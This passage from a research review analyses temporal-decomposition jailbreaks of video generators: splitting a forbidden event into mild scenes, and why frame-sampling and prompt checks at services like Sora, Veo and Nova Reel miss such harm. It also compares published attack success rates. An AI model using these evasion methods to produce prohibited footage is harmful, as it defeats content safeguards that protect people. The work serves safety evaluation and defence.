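| Gemini, judging directly | Separate | 67.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini, judging directly | Merged | 66.7% | 3.1% |
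| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Merged | 51.5% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Separate | 48.9% | 0.6% |
| Q16 | Merged | 34.9% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, without extra training | Separate | 25.9% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Merged | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Separate | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| LlavaGuard | Merged | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Having all the pictures was not enough to recognise the harmful stories, as with the picture sets of Lv and colleagues, and several dedicated safety tools missed nearly every one. Gemini did better when it had to describe the story before judging it, which made it work out how the panels were connected. Training helped Qwen2.5-VL even more. The training examples came from 30 of the 55 stories, and the model still caught 76.7% on the other 25, so it hadn't just memorised the plots. However, it also flagged 7.1% of the harmless stories.

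Access to the prompts made an even bigger difference. Gemini caught 92.6% of the same stories when given the user's first picture and the prompts, but at most 80.2% when given only the finished pictures. The prompts describe what the user wants each panel to show, which a checker with only the pictures has to infer.

The 97.3% is less certain because it comes from only 110 hateful stories, of which the check caught 107. The standard 95% confidence interval is about 92% to 99%, and the real uncertainty is greater because the 110 are 55 stories, each in two languages. The prompts also weren't designed to evade this check, and an attacker who knew about it could make each panel vaguer.

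The check may also stop a story too late. Leng and colleagues don't report how early it usually did so, and in the cat story the stereotype appears only in the last panel. If the check blocks that request, the user already has the other pictures. They can ask for the missing one in a new chat, where the check can't connect it to the earlier requests because its memory is limited to one session.

### What may not carry over to video

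The study covers hateful stories of two to five panels, but not violence, sexual content, or long and branching conversations. Its central finding probably applies to video, since a service that judges each clip separately has the same weakness as one that judges each picture separately. Its detection rates are much less likely to apply to video.

The prompt for a still picture describes most of what matters, but in a video the details the generator fills in matter more. A check that reads only prompts may therefore miss that a vase fell in the second clip. It would also have to examine the footage, which means hundreds of frames per clip instead of one picture. Words that appear in a speech bubble in a comic may be spoken in a video, and the check would then need to cover the sound too.

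Unlike the panels of a chat, clips in an editor have no natural order. Someone who requests the badly cracked vase, then the slightly cracked one, then the whole one appears to be making a film about a repair. If they reverse the clips in Scenebuilder, the film shows a vase breaking. A check on the session would have all the clips but would evaluate them as a repair, unless it ran again after the edit.

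### Films assembled outside the service

The company that makes the generator sometimes has no part in editing the clips together. Adobe's *Generate videos using Kling* advises users to break a script into short clips, keep characters consistent with reference images, and combine the clips into longer sequences. Adobe's editor then contains the assembled film, while Kling's developer has at most the separate requests. If the user downloads the clips and joins them in an offline program, neither company has the film.

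The first company able to check the whole film may then be the platform where the user publishes it. Leng and colleagues recommend that such platforms check finished stories, because only companies with access to the session can check during generation. The platform has the final order of the shots, the sound and any caption, but not the prompts. Detection rates of 77% to 80% for finished picture stories are the closest available estimate of what a platform could achieve, though a video is probably harder to judge.

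A watermark can help the platform trace the footage. All Omni videos contain SynthID, a mark that viewers can't see but software can detect. It identifies the clips as generated, but harmless clips carry it too, so the platform still has to judge the story.

The platform's rules may also differ from those of the generator's developer. If the platform allows videos of breaking vases, it has no reason to remove the film, even though the developer would have refused to make it. And if the user only shows the film privately, the film may never reach a platform.

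## Why checks on prompts and single frames miss the harm

When a user joins clips on their own computer, the service misses the harm because it never has the complete film. A service can also have the complete film and still miss the harm, if its output check judges frames one at a time. Cao and colleagues prove this for harm that depends on the order of events. Their argument has four steps:

1. A frame check scores each frame separately and blocks the clip if the highest score exceeds a threshold.
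2. Rearranging the frames leaves the highest score unchanged.
3. Some clips are harmful in one order and harmless in another.
4. The check therefore gives both versions the same verdict, whatever its threshold.

### Two clips made of the same frames

Suppose the vase service's frame check gives these invented scores to four frames:

| Frame | Harm score |
|---|---|
| A whole vase | 0.05 |
| A thin crack | 0.20 |
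| A crack from rim to foot | 0.30 |
| Two halves leaning apart | 0.35 |

In this order, the frames show a vase breaking, which the service forbids. In reverse, they show two halves coming together and a crack closing, which the service allows. The highest score is 0.35 for both clips, so any threshold either passes both or blocks both. A threshold of 0.40 lets the breaking vase through, and a threshold of 0.30 also blocks the harmless clip.

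The same holds for any number of frames. For a clip with frames $f_1, \dots, f_T$, a frame score $s$ and any rearrangement $\pi$,

$$\max_{1 \le t \le T} s(f_{\pi(t)}) = \max_{1 \le t \le T} s(f_t),$$

because the largest number in a list stays the same when the list is in a different order.

A frame check cannot block the breaking vase while passing the mending one. It can stop the breaking vase if its threshold is low enough to block every clip. The same limit applies to a more accurate image classifier, which still produces one score per frame, and to a rule that averages the scores or counts the suspicious frames.

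Some sequence-level harm remains when the frames are reordered, as when a clip insults people by showing them next to vermin. The proof doesn't cover that case, but a frame check that accepts each picture alone must still accept the two together. If one picture scores 0.10 and the other 0.15, the clip that joins them scores 0.15, the higher of the two.

Only the third step needs evidence from real videos. In the user study by Cao and colleagues, people wanted to block the harmful clips far more often in their original order than after shuffling. Shuffling changed the majority verdict for 37 of the 61 clips, and for 35 of those, most people wanted to block only the ordered version. Shuffling didn't make every clip harmless, so the proof applies to most of these clips but not all.

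How much the limit matters in practice depends on what else users ask for. A service that blocked every visible crack in a vase would also block films that museums and restorers want. The harmful clips in the study also had frames that people found no more objectionable than frames from ordinary videos, so a threshold strict enough to stop those clips would probably stop many ordinary videos too.

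### Checks that take in the whole video but ignore order

A service might replace the frame check with a model that processes the entire video. This doesn't help if the model turns each frame into a list of numbers and then averages the lists, since an average doesn't depend on order either. Cao and colleagues extend their proof to every model of this type. The proof doesn't apply to the many video models that also record each frame's position.

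They therefore tested X-CLIP, which measures how well a video matches a text, on 168 real videos of human actions, shuffling each video eight times. The average match score was 0.2429 in the right order and 0.2430 after shuffling. The ordered video scored higher than a shuffled one 49.9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

Changing the frame order barely affected X-CLIP's results in this test, but that may be because the actions in these videos were easy to recognise without it. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues found earlier that people can recognise most actions from shuffled frames, and a model can presumably recognise a swimmer from the pool. Pairs such as opening and closing a door would be a harder test. Cao and colleagues contrast X-CLIP with their whole-clip judge, whose average harm score fell from 0.522 to 0.318 after shuffling, but they measured this on clips selected for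 sequence-level harm. They make no claim about other models or videos.

### Events that fall between two samples

The proof assumes that the check scores every frame. A check that samples 8 frames out of 97 may give different results for a clip and its shuffled version, because shuffling moves other frames into the sampled positions. The results then differ by chance, not because the check detects order. Sampling can also miss the only frames that show the forbidden content.

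Suppose the broken vase is visible for $d$ seconds and the check takes a frame every $\Delta$ seconds. The check catches the event if it begins no more than $d$ seconds before a sample. If the event is equally likely to begin at any moment, the chance of missing it is

$$P(\text{missed}) = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{\Delta}\right).$$

For an event that is visible for 0.3 seconds, this gives:

| Sampling | Time between samples | Chance of missing the event |
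|---|---|---|
| 10 frames spread over a 30-second clip | 3 s | 90% |
| 10 frames spread over a 15-second clip | 1.5 s | 80% |
| 1 frame per second | 1 s | 70% |
| 2 frames per second | 0.5 s | 40% |
| 3 frames per second | 0.33 s | 10% |
| 4 frames per second | 0.25 s | 0% |

These figures are for a classifier that recognises the broken vase in every frame that shows it. If it recognises the vase in only 80% of those frames, a check at two frames per second misses the event about 52% of the time.

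The settings in the table are realistic. By default, the commercial tool described in Moderation API's *Analyze videos* samples one frame per second, up to 10 frames, spread evenly over the video. It flags the video if it flags any sampled frame. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, recommends its own video tool in *How to decide between Amazon Rekognition image and video API*. That tool uses the same model as Amazon's image moderation and samples two frames per second.

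Cost is one reason to sample so few frames. In AWS's price example, checking an image costs a tenth of a cent, so checking a minute of video at two frames per second costs 12 cents. Checking all 1,440 frames in a minute of 24-frame-per-second video would cost $1.44. AWS warns that longer intervals between samples save money but raise the risk of missing content that appears in between.

Cao and colleagues measured how often each problem occurs in 107 clips that passed an eight-frame check but that their judge considered harmful. When they scored all 97 frames of each clip, 35 clips had at least one frame above the threshold. These are sampling failures, which checking every frame catches. In the other 72 clips, every frame passed, so sampling more frames would not have changed the result.

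A service that checked every frame might not catch all of those 35. A clip's highest score across all 97 frames is never lower than its highest across 8 of them, and this is true of harmless clips too. To avoid blocking more harmless clips, the service might have to raise its threshold, which would let some of the 35 through again.

### What a reader of the whole prompt has to infer

Some prompt checks, like frame checks, miss meaning that depends on how the parts fit together. "The vase is whole and then cracked" and "the vase is cracked and then whole" contain the same words, so a word list blocks both or neither. A check that scores each sentence separately can't infer that a vase broke when one sentence puts it at a table's edge and another has a woman fetch a broom.

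A language model that reads the entire prompt has all the sentences in order, so it has neither limitation. To judge a temporal decomposition attack correctly, it has to infer what happens between the described moments, whether the footage will show it, and whether the rules forbid showing it. It should succeed when the description leaves little doubt about any of these, as with a prompt that ends with pieces on the floor.

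Some evidence suggests that more context helps detection. SceneSplit's moderation scores were higher for the whole prompt than for the average scene in four of five categories, and a Gemini model given all the panel descriptions of a picture story detected nearly every hateful story.

The second inference is often impossible from text alone. Google gives the example of a user who asks for "a video of a civil conflict". The generator could show extreme gore or a crowd with banners, and either would match the request. A prompt check has to give the same verdict for every clip that the prompt could produce. When Cao and colleagues made two clips from the same prompt, exactly one of the two was both harmful and missed by the frame check for 32% of requests.

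A service can avoid part of this difficulty if its rules cover the request as well as the footage. It can then refuse a prompt clearly meant to produce a breaking vase, even if the generator would have failed to show one. However, it will also refuse some harmless requests.

### The Temporal Moderation Gap

In a study published in September 2026, Cao and colleagues measured how often harmful clips pass both a word list and a frame check. They used 123 requests from the benchmark by Miao and colleagues, 52 for sequential action and 71 for coherent context. They submitted each request in four forms: unchanged, paraphrased, split into scenes, and rewritten by an automated search that learned from earlier clips. The generator LTX-Video then made four new clips from each prompt, or 492 for each form.

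The image classifier Q16 checked eight frames of each clip. A version of Qwen2.5-VL judged the whole clip by rating the same eight frames together, in order. An attempt succeeded if the prompt passed the word list, all eight frames passed Q16, and Qwen2.5-VL gave the clip a harm score above 0.5.

| Form of the prompt | Successful clips out of 492 | Success per clip | Requests with a success in four clips | Successful clips in which all 97 frames passed |
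|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 26 | 5.3% | 13.8% | 20 |
| Paraphrased | 19 | 3.9% | 13.8% | 12 |
| Split into scenes | 25 | 5.1% | 16.3% | 12 |
| Search | 37 | 7.5% | 21.1% | 28 |

Almost all the successes came from sequential-action requests, where the unchanged prompts succeeded in 12.5% of clips, the split prompts in 12.0% and the search in 16.3%.

The search did best on every measure, but its advantage over the unchanged prompts could be due to chance. It succeeded on 18 requests where the unchanged prompt failed, and failed on 9 where the unchanged prompt succeeded. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time.

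In an earlier run, Cao and colleagues scored the search on the same clips it had used to choose its prompts, and it appeared to succeed 46.7% of the time, compared with 11.7% for unchanged prompts. On new clips, the rates were 7.5% and 5.3%. The search had been choosing prompts that happened to produce a successful clip once.

The filters missed much of the material that the researchers gave them:

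| Filter | Material tested | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Unchanged prompts | 96.0% |
| Word list | Prompts from the search | 98.4% |
| Q16 on all 97 frames | 107 harmful clips that had passed on eight frames | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, one frame at a time | 64 saved clips that had passed on eight frames | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, one frame at a time | The 29 saved clips in which every frame passed Q16 | 75.9% |

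The last three rates come from clips that had already passed Q16 on eight frames, so they don't apply to harmful clips in general. Cao and colleagues don't report how many harmful clips the eight-frame check stopped, so its overall miss rate is unknown. They also didn't test a language model that reads the whole prompt, which might have stopped many of the euphemistic prompts that the word list missed.

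The success rates depend heavily on the threshold for Q16, which is uncertain. Across the plausible thresholds, unchanged prompts succeeded at least once in four clips for 26.9% to 61.5% of the sequential-action requests. At the chosen threshold, the rate was 32.7%. Human viewers agreed with 87% of the judge's positive verdicts on ordered clips, and correcting for this lowers the 32.7% to 28.5%.

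The problem also affects other open generators. Cao and colleagues submitted unchanged sequential-action prompts to four of them, with one clip for each of 40 requests, and between 29% and 46% succeeded, compared with 12.5% per clip for LTX-Video. It is unclear whether commercial services are as vulnerable, because the study tested a reconstruction of their checks and no live service.

### Why splitting added so little

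Splitting an event into scenes didn't raise the success rate, which is consistent with the proof that frame checks ignore the order of frames. That proof covers only the check, not prompts. Any prompt that leads the generator to show a slowly growing crack will get past the frame check, however the user phrased it.

The requests also left little for splitting to improve, because sequential-action prompts already describe an event in mild steps and 96% of the unchanged prompts passed the word list.

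SceneSplit nevertheless doubled the success rate on the same generator in Lee and colleagues' experiments, but the two studies define success differently. Lee and colleagues counted every harmful clip, including those with plainly visible gore or nudity, whereas Cao and colleagues counted only harmful clips that also passed the frame check. If splitting mainly helps the generator show the forbidden event clearly, it will raise Lee and colleagues' count but may leave Cao and colleagues' unchanged, because the frame check catches the clearer clips.

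The frame-by-frame results fit this explanation. Of the 25 successful clips from split prompts, 13 contained a frame that Q16 would have flagged if the check had sampled it, compared with 6 of the 26 from unchanged prompts. The numbers are small, but splitting seems to have made the harm more visible in single frames.

SceneSplit also revised its prompts over up to 15 attempts, whereas Cao and colleagues tested scene splitting without revisions.

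The study can't rule out a modest benefit from splitting, which would be easy to miss in a sample of this size. For sequential-action requests, split prompts did half a point worse per clip than unchanged ones. The 95% range for splitting is from about 7 points worse to 6 points better, and it should be somewhat wider because each prompt supplied four clips.

### What companies disclose about their checks

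Some of the most detailed public accounts of these checks describe discontinued products. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes child-safety checks that scanned two frames per second of each finished video and blocked the whole video if they classified it as unsafe. OpenAI also used a language model to check the prompt, any uploaded pictures or videos, and the output together for forbidden combinations. The company had adapted this model for certain topics, including deception and other people's intellectual property.

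Before Sora's release, outside testers made more than 15,000 generations and tried its storyboard and editing tools. They found gaps in the input and output filters, which OpenAI set out to close before launch. They also learned to make many attempts, keep the most worrying result, and build on it to produce content that a single prompt could not. OpenAI therefore knew by 2024 that a user could work towards prohibited footage in several steps.

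OpenAI also tested the checks with about 200 forbidden requests for nudity and suggestive content. The input checks stopped 97.25% of them, and the output checks raised the total to 97.59%, or about one more request. Temporal decomposition attacks are designed to get past input checks, so this test gives little evidence of how well the output checks would handle one.

For Sora 2, OpenAI added a reasoning monitor and written scene descriptions. A description could record that a vase was whole and later cracked, so a model reading it could recognise the order of events. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many frames the monitor received or whether it received them together. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published a month before the product closed, describes checks on outputs "across multiple video frames", which could equally mean comparing frames or judging each one separately.

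Amazon's generator could make films of up to two minutes from as many as 20 six-second shots, and the user could write a prompt for each shot. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Reel*, the service filtered the prompt and then the output, and refused to generate a film if either broke its rules. AWS doesn't explain whether the output filter assessed the shots separately or as one story. In the company's tests, the service blocked 96.4% of about 1,300 prompts that tried to obtain harmful content and accepted 92.1% of harmless ones. Amazon withdrew the generator on 30 September 2026, according to AWS's *Nova Reel*.

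Google's Veo documentation is less specific about method, with no sampling rate and no mention of the order of frames. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content in videos* describes a separate tool that customers can use on their own videos, which evaluates video "on a per-frame basis" and ignores the sound. Veo may use a quite different method.

Google recognises that harmless parts can combine into something harmful. Its report on Veo 3 describes a classifier that examines a caption and a video together, because the words "image of a pig" are harmless until they accompany a video of someone from a marginalised group. Google used this classifier to measure violations during the model's development, and the report doesn't say that the public service runs it on every clip. Attackers could use such details, so companies have a good reason to withhold them, and their silence isn't evidence that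 they check only single frames.

Other announcements focus on who or what appears in a video. The Next Web (2026) reports that ByteDance worked with an outside testing company before it released Seedance 2.0 internationally, and blocked generation from pictures or videos that contain real faces. Its video editor CapCut was also to block copyrighted characters. A check can often recognise such faces and characters from a single frame. Microsoft, which offered Sora 2 to business customers, says it moderates inputs and outputs and monitors for abuse.

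## What the reported success rates measure

Because companies disclose so little, outsiders know these attacks mainly through the success rates in research papers, which vary widely. Lee and colleagues found that SceneSplit succeeded for 84.1% of requests on Hailuo, while Fang and colleagues reported 12.9% on an open generator. Both figures can be correct because the two groups counted different things under different conditions.

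Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the estimates must be accurate. To show that accuracy alone isn't enough, they give the extreme example of defining a bad answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that definition perfectly, but the resulting success rate wouldn't measure safety.

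### What the judge receives

Chen and colleagues sample a frame every half second, about ten from a five-second clip, and count the clip as harmful if GPT-4o flags even one. Their success rates of 45% to 60% therefore exclude harm that GPT-4o could detect only across frames, and a clip of a slowly cracking vase would count as a failed attack. Four commercial services delivered clips with frames that GPT-4o flagged as unsafe, so their output checks either missed those frames or applied laxer rules.

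This method also gives the judge about ten chances to make a mistake on each five-second clip. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2% of harmless frames and its errors were independent, it would flag 18% of harmless clips. Neighbouring frames look alike, so errors tend to coincide and the real figure would be lower. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may treat borderline clips too harshly and can miss harmful content between sampled frames.

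Lee et al. and Peng et al. use a protocol that Miao et al. designed in 2024. A model receives one frame from each second of the clip, the prompt and a definition of the forbidden content, and scores the clip from 0% to 100%. Because the model has all the frames at once, it can detect a change across frames, such as a vase that is whole in one frame and cracked in the next. It can also detect content visible in a single frame, such as a vase in pieces. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

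The scale is lenient because Lee and colleagues count any score of 60% or more as a success, and a score of 60% means that the frames partly meet the definition and may be ambiguous. The sampling is also sparse, at five frames for a five-second clip. Miao and colleagues considered this sufficient because the generators of the time changed the picture only gradually, but newer generators can fit several events into a few seconds.

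Giving the judge the prompt is a particular problem for start-and-end attacks. Suppose a clip shows an intact vase and then a woman sweeping, but skips the fall. A judge who sees only the frames has little reason to report a breaking vase, but one who has also read a request for it may connect the two scenes and report it. Peng and colleagues give GPT-5 "the corresponding prompt" without specifying whether this is the forbidden request or its disguised version.

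Peng and colleagues' success rates of 60% to 70% may include sequence-level harm, harm visible in a single frame, and harm that GPT-5 inferred from the text prompt. To separate these, they would have to run GPT-5 again without the prompt, once on all the frames together and once on each frame alone. Only clips that GPT-5 flagged when it saw all the frames together, but not when it saw each frame alone, would count as sequence-level harm.

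Researchers usually defend such judges by citing their agreement with people. In the first version of their benchmark, Miao and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.889 between GPT-4 and human viewers for temporal risk, the highest of any category. But GPT-4 rated 81.3% of Pika's clips in that category unsafe, compared with 2.7% to 10.1% for the other three generators. If the correlation was calculated across all four generators together, a judge could achieve much of it just by distinguishing Pika's clips from the rest.

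Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *T2V-OptJail*, allow a closer comparison. Their attack searches for a new wording that passes the filter and keeps the meaning of the request. Both GPT-4o and people judged the resulting clips from four generators, and the overall success rates differ by less than 4 points. The time-related categories show larger disagreements. This table gives the human rate minus GPT-4o's, in percentage points:

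| Category | Pika | Luma | Kling | Open-Sora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential action | −4 | +8 | +2 | +6 |
| Dynamic variation | +8 | +10 | +2 | +6 |
| Coherent context | −4 | −6 | −4 | −10 |

Each figure is based on 50 requests, so no single difference means much. But people found more harm than GPT-4o did in dynamic variation on all four generators, and less in coherent context on all four. Four results would fall in the same direction by chance one time in eight, so this is only a hint. A plausible reason is that people watched the full videos and could notice changes that fell between GPT-4o's frames, while GPT-4o had been given the prompt and may have inferred links from it. These opposite errors largely cancel out in an overall average.

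### When the judge also steers the attack

In Lee and colleagues' method, a GPT-4o score below 60 guides the next revision of the prompt, and a score of 60 or more ends the search and counts as a success. The search therefore finds clips that GPT-4o scores highly, whether or not they are harmful.

A small error rate can grow considerably over 15 attempts. In the TEAR study, GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the clips that one generator made from ordinary prompts. If an attacker received 15 harmless clips and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be

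$$1 - (1 - 0.026)^{15} \approx 0.33.$$

The real effect could be smaller, because some attempts end in a refusal and successive clips for one request resemble each other. It could also be larger, because disguised requests for violence probably produce more borderline clips than ordinary prompts do.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, reports a comparison in which one attack had the highest success rate before a correction for the judge's false alarms and the lowest after it. The attack generates many samples and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. The researchers found evaluations more reliable when they collected several positive verdicts per request instead of stopping at the first.

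Using a different model for the final verdict than for the search also helps. Peng and colleagues use VideoLLaMA2, a video model, for feedback during the search and reserve GPT-5 for judging the results. A prompt that looks successful only because VideoLLaMA2 made an error then does not count as a success unless GPT-5 makes the same error.

The choice of judge can matter a great deal even without a search. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human verdicts on 596 chatbot answers. Two quantities describe each judge: recall, the share of harmful answers that it finds, and precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. Together they determine how far the reported success rate is from the true one:

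$$\frac{\text{reported rate}}{\text{true rate}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

A classifier trained for the task had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it would report 17% more successes than there were. The three general language models had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recalls ranged from 0.65 down to 0.06. The one with the lowest recall would report at most 7% of the true number. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) likewise concludes that a reported rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. Both studies concern text, so their numbers don't apply to video. But Lee, Chen and Peng and their colleagues report neither precision nor recall for the clips in their experiments, so their rates are hard to correct.

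### The same attack in two studies

Peng and colleagues reran SceneSplit on two services that Lee and colleagues had tested, and got much lower success rates. They found 52.3% instead of 68.6% on Sora 2, and 56.0% instead of 78.6% on Kling.

Much of the gap comes from the choice of requests. Peng and colleagues used all 14 categories of the benchmark, while Lee and colleagues left out public figures, copyright and coherent context. In the rerun on Sora 2, SceneSplit succeeded for only 10%, 10% and 40% of the requests in those categories. Averaging the other 11 gives

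$$\frac{20+42+72+64+68+62+58+76+68+68+74}{11} \approx 61.1\%.$$

The same calculation for Kling gives 65.6%.

| SceneSplit's success rate | Sora 2 | Kling |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun, all 14 categories | 52.3% | 56.0% |
| Rerun, the 11 shared categories | 61.1% | 65.6% |
| Original study, the same 11 categories | 68.6% | 78.6% |

The gap shrinks from 16 points to 7.5 on Sora 2, and from 23 points to 13 on Kling. The remaining gap on Sora 2 is about as large as sampling error could produce, but the one on Kling is clearly larger than that.

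The change of judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5 doesn't explain the remainder well. A stricter judge should have lowered the rates for unmodified prompts too, but over the same 11 categories those rates rose slightly in the rerun, from 30.5% to 37.3% on Sora 2 and from 37.2% to 41.5% on Kling.

The number of attempts allowed is a better candidate for explaining the remaining difference on Kling. Lee and colleagues allowed 15, and Peng and colleagues don't state how many they allowed in the rerun. When Lee and colleagues cut the limit from 15 to 5, SceneSplit's success rate fell by 17 percentage points on Veo 2, 15 on Luma Ray2 and 12 on Hailuo. A lower limit in the rerun could therefore account for the whole difference.

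### A reversed ranking

Even at these lower rates, SceneSplit succeeded far more often than DACA, which divides a request by attributes such as objects and surroundings instead of by time. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, SceneSplit succeeded for 51% to 56% of requests, DACA for 17% to 21%, and unmodified prompts for 33% to 39%.

Others had also found DACA weak. Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 27% to 33%, about the same as for unmodified prompts. Liu and colleagues found that DACA did worse than unmodified prompts on all four generators. On Open-Sora, for example, DACA succeeded 22.3% of the time and unmodified prompts 55.7%, as scored by GPT-4o.

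In September 2026, Fang and colleagues found the opposite. Their method, TempQ-Jail, collects several kinds of disguised prompts and predicts which ones are worth submitting first. They compared it with six earlier attacks on one open generator, CogVideoX-5B, protected by a prompt check based on the language model GPT-4o mini. They gave every attack the same 70 forbidden requests and at most ten submissions per request, counting refused prompts toward that limit.

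The table shows how many requests succeeded within five or ten submissions. "Harm" means the clip was harmful and matched the request, and "lasting harm" means the danger also persisted. The two start-and-end attacks come from Chen and colleagues (March) and Peng and colleagues (July). SPARK is the method that Chen and colleagues call VEIL.

| Attack | Harm within 5 | Lasting harm within 5 | Lasting harm within 10 |
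|---|---|---|---|
| TempQ-Jail | 63.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| T2V-OptJail | 57.1% | 44.3% | 57.1% |
| DACA | 55.4% | 43.4% | 61.4% |
| Start and end, July 2026 | 34.3% | 26.6% | 38.6% |
| SPARK | 18.6% | 17.7% | 21.4% |
| Start and end, March 2026 | 19.1% | 13.1% | 20.0% |
| SceneSplit | 18.3% | 12.9% | 24.3% |

For lasting harm within five submissions, DACA leads SceneSplit by about 30 points, well outside the margin of error of about 14 points. TempQ-Jail's 4.6-point lead over T2V-OptJail is well within sampling error. Fang and colleagues report no results for unmodified prompts, so their comparison doesn't show whether any of the attacks did better than asking openly.

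Most failures happened after the prompt check. About 84% of submissions for SceneSplit, and a similar share for the March start-and-end attack, passed the check but produced safe videos. The check blocked none of the start-and-end attack's prompts, but only 2.2% of them led to lasting harm. For DACA, 72.7% of submissions passed but produced safe videos. Comparing these rates favors the weaker attacks because Fang and colleagues stopped submitting prompts for a request after its first full success. DACA's easier requests therefore dropped out early, while its harder ones kept adding failures.

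Jiayang Liu is an author of both the July paper that ranks SceneSplit far above DACA and the September paper that ranks it far below. Liu is also an author of the T2V-OptJail paper.

### Weighing the explanations

The reversal remains when harm isn't required to last. DACA then succeeds for 55.4% of requests within five submissions and SceneSplit for 18.3%.

The selection of requests doesn't explain the difference either. Fang and colleagues started with 90 and kept the 70 for which every attack could supply at least ten usable prompts. Suppose SceneSplit would have achieved lasting harm for all 20 missing requests and DACA for none of them. Even under this extreme assumption, SceneSplit would trail DACA, with 32% of the 90 requests against 34%. The 70 requests cover six categories, none specifically about time. But Peng and colleagues report results for five of these six, and in those SceneSplit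 averages 60% to 69% and DACA 19% to 27%.

DACA's high rate probably owes much to the number of attempts. Peng and colleagues fed its prompts directly to the video services, apparently one per request. If each attempt succeeded 18% of the time, independently of the others, five attempts would give

$$1 - (1 - 0.18)^5 \approx 0.63.$$

The true figure would be lower, because some requests are much harder than others and repetition helps less with those. Still, the 55.4% that Fang and colleagues measured is compatible with a weak attack tried five times. The same arithmetic affects the July ranking, because SceneSplit could revise its prompts and DACA could not.

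SceneSplit's low rate is harder to explain. Its 18.3% within five submissions is less than half of the 42.7% that Lee and colleagues measured for a single attempt on Veo 2. Fang and colleagues did put it at a disadvantage by fixing each attack's prompts in advance, whereas SceneSplit normally revises a prompt after each failure. But when Lee and colleagues tested it without revisions, it still reached 46.4% on Veo 2 within five attempts. The language model that writes the scenes seems to matter little, since the full method's rate stayed between 76% and 79% when Lee and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with two other models.

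Clip length is a better explanation for the ranking. Fang and colleagues generated clips of roughly two seconds (17 frames at about 8 frames per second). On Veo 2, 89% of SceneSplit's successful prompts had four or five scenes. In a 17-frame clip, five scenes would get three or four frames each, less than half a second. A start-and-end attack has to fit a beginning, an event and an ending into the same two seconds. DACA's parts can all appear in one picture, so a short clip does little to weaken it. T2V-OptJail explicitly favours prompts that make many individual frames resemble the forbidden request, so it should also work well in short clips. The ranking fits this explanation, but Fang and colleagues tested only one clip length.

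A weak generator would make the problem worse. In 2024, Miao and colleagues attributed three generators' low rates on temporal risk to their inability to show complex movements and changes. *SafeGen-Bench* therefore treats safety scores as irrelevant when a generator can't follow the prompt or produce a good video. But weakness isn't a sufficient explanation. SceneSplit reached 82.3% on LTX-Video, another open generator, though with feedback and up to 15 attempts. DACA did poorly on Open-Sora, so an open generator doesn't automatically favour it.

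The system that Fang and colleagues built has no output check, which may have helped DACA. On a commercial service, an image classifier can catch forbidden content shown in plain view, but nothing could catch it here. The missing check can't have hurt SceneSplit, because most of its clips were harmless, and a check would not have changed that.

The reimplementation may also be at fault. Fang and colleagues wrote or adapted the prompts for all the attacks, and they report no test in which their version of SceneSplit reproduced a published rate. Poorly divided prompts would pass the check and produce harmless clips, as 84% of the submissions did.

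Some of those clips may not have been harmless. Fang and colleagues mention a video evaluator used for every attack, but they don't describe it or give the rule for deciding whether danger persisted. They also state that only they viewed the videos, to score the outcomes. If danger was judged frame by frame, a theft with no visible wallet would have counted as safe. The 84% could then include harm that appears only across a sequence of frames.

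The July ranking is probably the better guide to commercial services, where clips last longer and attackers can revise their prompts. But it is weak evidence that dividing a request by time works better than dividing it by attributes, because the two attacks probably didn't have the same number of attempts. The September comparison corrects that imbalance, but its clips are so short that they put time-based attacks at a disadvantage.

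### An experiment that would settle the ranking

A small experiment could distinguish between the two most likely reasons for SceneSplit's low rate. Fang and colleagues could submit their existing SceneSplit and DACA prompts to one open generator twice, once for two-second clips and once for five-second clips. If SceneSplit's rate rises sharply with length and DACA's doesn't, the short clips were the main problem. If SceneSplit's rate stays near 18%, the prompts are probably poor, and the next step would be to repeat the test with prompts from Lee and colleagues.

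A reliable ranking requires a larger study with at least one open generator and one commercial service. For every request, the researchers would make five clips with each attack and five with the unmodified prompt. They would run the attacks once with fixed lists of prompts and once with feedback, using the same language model to write all the prompts. The final judgment should not involve the model that provides the feedback.

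The study would need about 390 requests to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between two attacks whose success rates are near 50% and differ by 10 points. It would need fewer if the researchers compared the attacks request by request. Testing SceneSplit, DACA, one start-and-end attack and the unmodified prompts on 390 requests would take 7,800 clips per generator for the fixed lists alone. That is a reason to start with an open generator, which has no fee per clip.

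Raters should judge each clip without seeing the prompt or knowing which attack produced it. One group would watch whole clips and another would see single frames. The researchers could then report four outcomes for each attack: refused, passed but safe, visibly harmful, and harmful only as a sequence. The ranking of attacks may well depend on which kind of harm they count, since DACA could produce the most visible harm but almost no sequence-level harm.

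## Checks that judge the whole sequence

A check that scores frames one at a time can't tell a breaking vase from a mending one, so a service that wants to stop the growing crack has to judge more of the sequence at once. Researchers have tried four ways of doing this. The service can infer from the prompt what must happen between the described moments. It can show the finished frames in order to a vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text together. It can have one model describe the clip in words and another moderate the description. Or it can check the video while the generator is still making it. (Suppressing unsafe concepts inside the generator is a separate line of defence.)

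These remedies address different failures. A check can fail because of order-blindness, sparse sampling or missing context. Missing context means that the check receives only part of the relevant information, such as a prompt that leaves out the fall.

| Check | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Tested against temporal decomposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the missing events from the prompt | Missing context | A language model processes every request and may change harmless ones | Yes, against scene splitting on six services |
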